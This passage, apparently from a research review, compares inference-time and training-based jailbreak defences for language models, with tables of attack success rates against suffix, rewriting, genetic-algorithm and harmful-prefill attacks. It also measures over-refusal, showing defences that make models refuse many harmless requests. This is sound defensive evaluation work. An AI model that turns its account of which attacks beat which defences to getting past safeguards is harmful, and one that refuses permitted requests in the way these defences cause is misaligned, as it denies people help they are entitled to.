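Moving a method to a type of model it was not designed for is a bigger change. Kim and colleagues did this when they used SafeInfer, which was built for ordinary chat models, as a baseline for SafeRemind on two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models. They scored the same answers with two versions of Llama Guard. The table shows the share of answers judged safe, first without SafeInfer and then with it.

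| Model and requests | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, JailbreakBench | 53.0% → 66.0% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| 7B, AdvBench | 51.9% → 63.7% | 63.1% → 70.0% |
| 8B, JailbreakBench | 67.0% → 78.0% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| 8B, AdvBench | 71.0% → 86.7% | 77.9% → 55.6% |

The measured benefit of SafeInfer depends on the judge. Llama Guard 3 rated SafeInfer safer than no defence in all eight of the paper's combinations of model and request set. Llama Guard 4 rated it less safe in five, equally safe in one and safer in two.

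With SafeInfer, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers containing refusal phrases fell on all four request sets, for example from 65.6% to 41.5% on AdvBench. Kim and colleagues suggest that SafeInfer forces refusals while ignoring the model's reasoning, but that should have raised the share. The answers may have become confused, or the settings may not have suited the model. SafeInfer needs a choice of attention heads, layer and steering strength, and Banerjee found the best strength on other models. Anyone applying it to a reasoning model should choose these settings again and read some of the answers before treating the result as a fair test.

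Leaving a baseline untuned can also put it at a disadvantage when the new method is tuned. Hazimeh and colleagues used the released settings for their baselines and rightly did not tune them on the test attacks. But they used separate validation data to tune only ReFuse, searching 99 weights and many thresholds and choosing the best pair for each model. Testers should give every method a similar amount of tuning on the same validation data, or use default settings for all of them.

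Default settings may also suit one model much better than another. Dang and colleagues report that ROSE reduced the average ASR by about two-thirds on Llama 3.1 but hardly at all on Qwen2.5. Either ROSE does not work well on Qwen, or it needed a different strength there. Trying a few strengths on validation data would help show which.

Reproduced attacks also differ from the originals. To save resources, Luo and Han replaced GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-13B as the model that rewrites requests in one attack. In a translation attack, they used Google Translate instead of native speakers. If such a change weakens an attack, every defence tested against it looks stronger, including the baselines.

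### SafeDecoding's scores in different papers

Several groups have run SafeDecoding, so it is a good test of how well an older result holds up. The table compares the original 2024 results with Shen and colleagues' 2026 rerun. Judging in the original was based on matching refusal phrases, while the rerun used a language model, Qwen-max, as the judge.

| Test | Model | Attack | Judge | ASR, no defence | ASR, SafeDecoding |
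|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vicuna | Suffix | Keywords | 100% | 4% |
| Rerun | Vicuna | Suffix | Qwen-max | 96% | 0% |
| Original | Vicuna | Rewriting | Keywords | 88% | 4% |
| Rerun | Vicuna | Rewriting | Qwen-max | 76% | 4% |
| Original | Vicuna | Genetic algorithm | Keywords | 88% | 0% |
| Rerun | Vicuna | Genetic algorithm | Qwen-max | 86% | 0% |
| Rerun | Vicuna | 10-token prefill | Qwen-max | 66.7% | 65.8% |
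| Original | Llama 2 | Rewriting | Keywords | 18% | 4% |
| Rerun | Llama 3.1 | Rewriting | Qwen-max | 10% | 8% |
| Rerun | Llama 3.1 | 40-token prefill | Qwen-max | 46.4% | 34.9% |
| Rerun | Qwen3-8B | Rewriting | Qwen-max | 26% | 16% |
| Rerun | Qwen3-8B | Genetic algorithm | Qwen-max | 6% | 14% |

Wang, Zhu and Cheng's tests of SSD on Vicuna gave the same attack success rates as the rerun for suffix and rewriting attacks, both of which are made in the prompt. This is good evidence that the original result is sound for this model and these attacks.

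For both the rewriting attack and the genetic algorithm, the average harm scores in the original paper and the rerun match to two decimal places (1.22 and 1.08), even though different models did the scoring. This could be a coincidence, since both scores are close to the minimum of 1. But Shen and colleagues may have copied them from the original paper, and that possibility makes the rerun somewhat weaker as independent confirmation.

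SafeDecoding's advantage does not extend to every model and attack. It had almost no effect against 10-token prefills on Vicuna, while Self-Reminder reduced the ASR to 15.8%. On Qwen3-8B, it made the genetic algorithm attack more successful. SafeDecoding would therefore be a weak choice as the only baseline in a paper about recovery from harmful openings.

On Llama 2, SafeDecoding looks unnecessary in the original paper's HEx-PHI test but very effective in the SafeInfer paper's HEx-PHI test, mostly because the attack success rates without a defense were so different. A tester who cites either result should also give the undefended rate.

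### Choosing a set of baselines

A tester with limited time can cover the main alternatives with five baselines:

1. **The undefended model**, with the same system prompt, decoding settings and number of attempts as the defended one. If the new defence involves training, a matched-training control is needed as well.
2. **One cheap prompt method.** Self-Reminder is a sensible default because many researchers have run it and it often works better than its simplicity suggests. It should appear with its needless refusals, which rose sharply on Llama 3.1.
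3. **One decoding method.** SafeDecoding suits tests of attacks in the prompt, especially on models like Vicuna. For harmful prefills, SSD is a stronger choice because its creators designed it for that problem.
4. **One guard model.** A small trial should compare at least two guards, each reading the request alone and then the request with the answer. The best version on validation data goes into the main test.
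5. **The strongest recent rival** that works with the same access to the model. For a steering method tested on the attacks in the TERM paper, AdaSteer would have been a natural choice before TERM appeared. Its average ASR was the lowest of the seven baselines on all three main models.

The tester should choose the baselines before seeing how the new method performs, because afterwards it is tempting to drop one that does too well. The paper should give the reason if a type of baseline cannot run, as with decoding methods on a service that returns only text.

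A small team can run this set. Running the new method and five baselines on 100 requests, with four attacks and five attempts each, produces 12,000 answers. Generating the attacks may take longer than running the defences, particularly if each attack adapts to each defence. CASCADE, which tested far more combinations, used about 2,200 GPU hours.

Before the main test, each older method should pass a check on a model that its creators used. For Self-Reminder, a tester could repeat the suffix attack on Vicuna, where the earlier results were 42% and 40%. With 50 requests, a result of 42% is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 56%, so a new result of 35% would not be a concern, but 80% would. The usual causes of such a large difference are a different system prompt, a missing closing reminder, a wrong chat template or a different judge.

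The tester should move the method to the new model only after reproducing it on the original one, because changing one thing at a time makes problems easier to find. If Self-Reminder works on Vicuna but fails on a reasoning model, the tester can try the reminder in other positions before concluding that the method doesn't transfer. If a method needs major changes to run at all, the tester should give it a different name, such as "SafeInfer, adapted for reasoning models".

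The paper should print or link to everything another group would need to reproduce the baseline: the exact prompt text, the code version, the settings and how the tester chose them, the number of attempts and the judge. It should also mark every result copied from an earlier paper, so that readers can tell which rows of a table come from the same experiment.

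## Comparing self-correcting defences with older inference-time methods

There is little direct evidence on whether a model trained to retract harmful text is safer than an ordinary model using an older method such as SafeDecoding. Papers on the two kinds of defence mostly use different baselines because they address different questions.

### Different baselines for different questions

Zhang and colleagues compared their backtracking models with matched-training controls. Sel and colleagues compared RLBF with a model that received the same rewards except those for backtracking. These controls show whether learning to retract text adds anything to the rest of the training. Neither experiment included a published inference-time defence, so the results don't show whether a method that needs less compute would protect the model equally well.

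Decoding papers usually compare the new method with published defences. Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against six, Dang and colleagues tested TERM against seven, and *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) tested a method that adjusts only the first token against nine. These comparisons help an operator choose a method but don't explain why one does better than another. The best method may do better because of extra training data or a better helper model, not its decoding rule. Xu and colleagues' test of the expert model by itself helps check for this.

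The two groups of papers overlap a little. *DoubtProbe* (2026) tests 12 versions of nine published defences, including SmoothLLM, ICD, two forms of Self-Reminder, and RAIN, the 2023 method in which the model checks its own text and rewinds.

Some self-correction papers also report a measure that papers on older methods don't. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models to recover from unsafe reasoning and reports a recovery rate, the share of unsafe reasoning traces that still end in a safe answer. Its baselines are the original model and other reinforcement-learning methods. The recovery rate can be misleading because it is calculated over a different set of unsafe traces for each model. Suppose model A reasons unsafely on 50 of 100 harmful requests and recovers on 40, while model B reasons unsafely on 10 and recovers on 5. A has the better recovery rate, 80% against 50%, but if safe reasoning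 always leads to a safe answer, A gives 10 harmful answers and B gives 5.

### What an equal comparison requires

A fair comparison would test both methods on the same base model and the same requests. The backtracking models started from versions of Gemma and Llama without safety training, whereas SafeDecoding usually runs on chat models. A tester could solve this by running four systems: the matched-training control, the control with SafeDecoding, the backtracking model, and the backtracking model with SafeDecoding. Comparing the second and third would show which method works better, and the fourth would show whether they work better together. The control and the backtracking model would each need their own SafeDecoding expert. The tester should also check that SafeDecoding's list of shared tokens does not exclude the reset token at the start of an answer.

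The methods being compared must also start their answers from the same point. Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR) cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's attack success rate (ASR) by about 40 percentage points on requests with a harmful prefix. On AdvBench, Phan and colleagues measured a drop from 0.96% to 0.83%, because the model already refused nearly every request. Comparing the 40-point drop with another method's result on plain requests would mostly show the difference between the tests.

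Equal compute is harder to arrange, because training uses a fixed amount however many people use the model, while a check uses more with every answer. Sel and colleagues needed about 800 GPU hours per model for RLBF, or 2.88 million GPU-seconds. A check that takes half a GPU-second per answer uses that much after 5.76 million answers, so training would use less compute overall only for a service that gives more answers than that. Papers should report training compute and compute per answer separately. If a self-check makes answers 30% slower, the tester can also give SafeDecoding a guard model that uses the same extra time.

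The over-refusal rate (ORR) should be equal too, and most of these methods have a setting that can adjust it. A tester can lower the score of the reset token in a backtracking model or change $\alpha$ in SafeDecoding. PSR has no such setting in its original form, but the tester could require "harmful" to be more probable than "harmless" by a chosen margin. SafePath has nothing to adjust because its primer is fixed.

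Finally, the test needs a rule for text that the user sees before the system retracts it. A strict rule counts an answer as harmful if any harmful text reached the screen. Suppose harmful text begins at token 30 and the model detects it at token 64. With a buffer that hides the latest 20 tokens, the user has already seen 15 harmful ones. With a 40-token buffer, the user has seen none. The paper should state the buffer size and report the ASR for both the displayed text and the final text. SafeDecoding never retracts anything, so it should stream without a buffer. Otherwise, its measured latency would include an unnecessary delay.

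### Direct tests

Three searches of arXiv found no study that directly compares trained backtracking with SafeDecoding, although one may exist elsewhere. Several studies make similar comparisons.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares rollback with two decoding methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CARE holds back the latest 40 tokens in a buffer, and a guard model checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard finds harm, CARE deletes the buffer and the model writes a short criticism of its own answer, beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The model then continues its answer from that criticism. CARE can do this up to five times.

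The two decoding methods are contrastive decoding, which subtracts the token scores of an uncensored model from those of the protected model, and ARGS, which uses the guard's score to favour safer tokens. Hu and colleagues tested each method in two ways, applying it to every token or only after a rollback. The table shows the results on BeaverTails requests at the strongest settings. Quality is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to one of its own. Wait is the number of tokens the model writes while the user sees nothing new.

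| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, every token | 6.55% | 0.01% | – |
| Contrastive decoding, after rollback | 4.57% | 49.63% | 57.7 |
| ARGS, every token | 11.59% | 53.12% | – |
| ARGS, after rollback | 6.59% | 56.20% | 61.1 |
| Rollback, then an ordinary retry | 10.06% | 58.34% | 66.2 |
| Rollback, then self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95% | 57.1 |

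Without a defence, 12.28% of answers were harmful. Contrastive decoding ruined the answers when it ran on every token but worked fairly well when it ran only after an alarm. The timing of the intervention therefore mattered more than the choice between contrastive decoding and self-criticism, which had almost the same rate of harmful answers. An operator can therefore also combine rollback with a decoding method.

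Rollback alone did little to reduce harmful answers. Most of the further reduction came from the apology, since inserting only its opening words after a rollback cut harmful answers to 6.09%. This resembles prefilling a refusal, which was already known to work well.

A larger buffer made CARE safer but lengthened the wait. At an average wait of 120 tokens, about 1% of answers were harmful with a larger buffer, compared with around 4.5% with more retries. At 50 tokens per second, 120 tokens take 2.4 seconds.

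CARE's comparison includes a method that subtracts a harmful model throughout decoding, but not SafeDecoding, which adds a cautious expert for two tokens. CARE also does not measure needless refusals. It uses the term "guard model" for both the model that triggers rollbacks and the HarmBench classifier that scores the answers. If these are the same model, the test favours every version with rollback, so a replication should use different models.

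Shen and colleagues tested both SafeDecoding and Self-Examination, in which the model checks its finished answer. Self-Examination is simpler than the newer self-correcting defences, but like them it relies on the model to recognise its own harmful text. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Defence | Suffix | Rewriting | 10-token prefill | 40-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
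| Vicuna | None | 96% | 76% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Vicuna | SafeDecoding | 0% | 4% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Vicuna | Self-Examination | 12% | 14% | 29.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 0% | 10% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | SafeDecoding | 0% | 8% | 52.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Self-Examination | 0% | 8% | 26.7% | 20.9% |

SafeDecoding defended Vicuna better when the attack was in the prompt, and Self-Examination defended both models better once a harmful answer had begun. Self-Examination also lowered maths scores less. On FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, Vicuna gave a useful answer 79.2% of the time without a defence, 70.7% with Self-Examination and 49.9% with SafeDecoding.

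Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, compared a trained self-correcting defence with older methods that act on the prompt. They trained models on reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. After each step of its reasoning, the trained model writes a marker for "safe", "unsafe" or "rethink". One of the baselines, Erase-and-Check, deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains. These are the ASRs for JailbreakBench requests, with attacks prepared on other models:

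| Defence | Rewriting, Llama 3 8B | Rewriting, Mistral 7B | Suffix, Llama 3 8B | Suffix, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 40% | 36% | 53% |
| SmoothLLM | 33% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Perplexity filter | 52% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 10% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | 1% | 11% | 2% | 5% |

The trained model and Erase-and-Check both kept the ASR to about 10% or less in all four columns. The trained model did better than Erase-and-Check in three of them, though the perplexity filter matched or beat the trained model against suffix attacks. The trained model's results may partly reflect its training data, because Zhu and colleagues trained it on AdvBench, which supplied some of the JailbreakBench requests. This comparison has no matched-training control. The system hides unsafe text only after the model finishes, so it would need to hold back the whole answer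 to meet the strict display rule.

Phan and colleagues compared PSR with six guard models on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. NemoGuard was the strongest of the guard models. Over six sets of harmful requests, they report two wins, three losses and a tie for NemoGuard against PSR, but their figures show three wins for NemoGuard and two for PSR. PSR had the advantage of not needing a separate eight-billion-parameter model.

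*SafeBehavior* (2025) also compares a self-correcting defence with an older inference-time method. Its defence has a model infer the user's intent, examine its own answer and revise it, and the seven baselines include SafeDecoding.

### The June 2026 test on reasoning models

In June 2026, Ri and colleagues ran the broadest independent test of the newer defences, comparing three inference-time and six training-based methods on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. The harmful prompts were 2,000 jailbreak-style requests from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot, which all test for needless refusals.

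Four guard models classified each final answer as a refusal or not. The rates below average the four classifications, so an answer that three models classified as a refusal counts as 0.75 of a refusal. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the ORR.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | gpt-oss-20b | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% | 70.6% / 21.2% |
| PSR | 86.9% / 6.1% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 38.0% / 43.5% |
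| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 32.5% / 44.9% |
| SafePath, zero-shot | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 30.7% / 49.1% |

No method improved both ASR and ORR on any model. PSR had no effect on Qwen's ASR. On Olmo, it nearly halved the ASR but doubled the ORR.

A method that raises the ORR should at least do better than refusing at random. Suppose a system refuses a random share of the requests that the undefended model would have answered, until its ORR matches that of the defence. Its ASR would then be

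$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{random}} = \mathrm{ASR}_0 \cdot \frac{100-\mathrm{ORR}}{100-\mathrm{ORR}_0},$$

where the subscript 0 marks the undefended model and all rates are percentages. For PSR on Olmo, this gives 50.6%. The actual 38.0% is clearly better, so PSR did distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent. On Phi-4, random refusal would give 22.6%, well below PSR's 32.7%. SafeRemind and SafePath also did worse than random refusal on Phi-4. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences largely push models towards over-refusal, and this calculation supports them most strongly for Phi-4.

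None of the training-based methods improved both rates on any of the four models either. STAR-1 trains on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, SafeKey adds training on the key sentence that turns the reasoning towards safety, and R1-ACT inserts a step that assesses harm. ThinkSafe uses safe reasoning from the model itself. STAIR and RAPO also reward or prefer better safety reasoning. The table shows three of the models.

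| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
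| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

On Olmo, RAPO reduced the ASR to 17.7% but raised the ORR to 49.9%. Its training included 300 WildJailbreak examples, so the model was trained on requests similar to most of the harmful test prompts.

Fine-tuning on STAR-1 made gpt-oss-20b far more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests. This may have happened because the fine-tuning weakened the effects of the model's original safety training, but the comparison has no matched-training controls to confirm it. A copy of the model fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary reasoning examples would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning alone.

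### Decisions made before the reasoning starts

Ri and colleagues also investigated why these defences don't do better. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the hidden state of the first reasoning token, whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer, was 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%. A classifier given only the word the model had written did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply near the end of the input, before the model had written anything.

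The classifier shows that the outcome is largely predictable, but later reasoning might still be able to change it. To test this, Ri and colleagues cut reasoning traces short and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight answers. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin flip. After 20% of the reasoning, the average disagreement was below 0.2.

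If the model went on reasoning after the cut, this is strong evidence that the early text determines the answer. If it had to answer immediately, as in a related test in the same paper, the result shows only that the eight answers agreed with one another, and they might still differ from the answer the model would give after reasoning fully.

Three language models labelled each sentence in the traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. The others nearly always moved the answer in the expected direction, so useful deliberation does occur, but rarely. The inference-time defences mostly made it rarer. For example, PSR reduced the average number of switches per trace on Olmo from 1.43 to 0.48.

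Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision is not always a fault, since some requests are clear from the start. They note that their study covers only open-weight models of moderate size and measures only refusal and compliance, not deception, privacy or multi-turn conversations. The study didn't include SafeDecoding, Self-Reminder or a model trained to backtrack, so its results can't be used to rank the older methods against the newer ones.

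### What the Olmo result means for 1,000 requests

Test sets contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but a real service receives far more harmless ones. Suppose Olmo receives 1,000 sensitive-looking requests, 10 of which are harmful.

| | No defence | PSR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (of 10 requests) | 7.1 | 3.8 | −3.3 |
| Needless refusals (of 990 requests) | 210 | 431 | +221 |

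PSR would prevent about 3 harmful answers and cause about 221 more needless refusals, or 68 for each harmful answer prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. An operator might accept that many refusals to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent a rude joke.

Both the harmless and the harmful prompts here are harder than ordinary traffic. Researchers built the harmless sets to provoke refusals, and the undefended Olmo refused 21.2% of those prompts, compared with only 3.9% of XSTest prompts. The harmful prompts are also harder than plain AdvBench requests, of which Olmo answered only 3.4%. In everyday use, PSR would probably cause fewer needless refusals and prevent fewer harmful answers. An operator would have to measure both on its own traffic.

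### Why the original results looked better

The three inference-time methods appeared to reduce harm substantially in their original papers. The retest differed from those papers in many ways, as the table shows for PSR.

| | Original test | Retest by Ri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ordinary chat and base models | Reasoning models |
| Main harmful requests | HEx-PHI with harmful prefixes | WildJailbreak and FORTRESS |
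| Text checked | The answer | The reasoning only |
| Number of checks | Up to 8, or until the end | Up to 4 |
| Verdict | Compares the probabilities of two words | Searches a short written reply for words such as "harmful" |
| Decoding | Greedy | Sampling |
| Harmless tests | Summaries, maths and knowledge questions | 2,885 sensitive-looking requests |

The placement and number of checks may matter most. Four checks, one every 32 tokens, cover only the first 128 tokens of reasoning that could run to 16,384. If Qwen spends those 128 tokens restating the request, PSR has nothing to correct, and the final answer goes unchecked. This could explain why Qwen's ASR did not change. A fairer test of PSR as a published method would also check the final answer.

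Ri and colleagues also changed SafeRemind. Kim and colleagues had inserted a long reminder when entropy at a line break fell below a fixed value. Ri and colleagues instead inserted a two-sentence reminder, up to three times, when entropy dropped suddenly within ten tokens.

The requests also differed in difficulty. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B's ASR was 11.9% on AdvBench, 32.0% on HEx-PHI and 91.2% on FORTRESS.

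Kim and colleagues also used Llama Guard to judge whether an answer was safe, while Ri and colleagues used four guard models to judge whether it was a refusal. A reply that neither refuses nor gives harmful information would count as safe in the original SafeRemind test but raise the ASR in the retest. Scoring the saved answers for harmful content as well would show how often this happened.

SafePath is the easiest of the three to compare, because Ri and colleagues inserted the same short primer as the original zero-shot version. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, the primer cut measured harm by more than half on two models. In the retest, it reduced the ASR by 57% on Olmo, 33% on Phi-4, 22% on Qwen and 15% on gpt-oss-20b. The reduction therefore exceeded half on only one of the four models, Olmo, where the ORR more than doubled.
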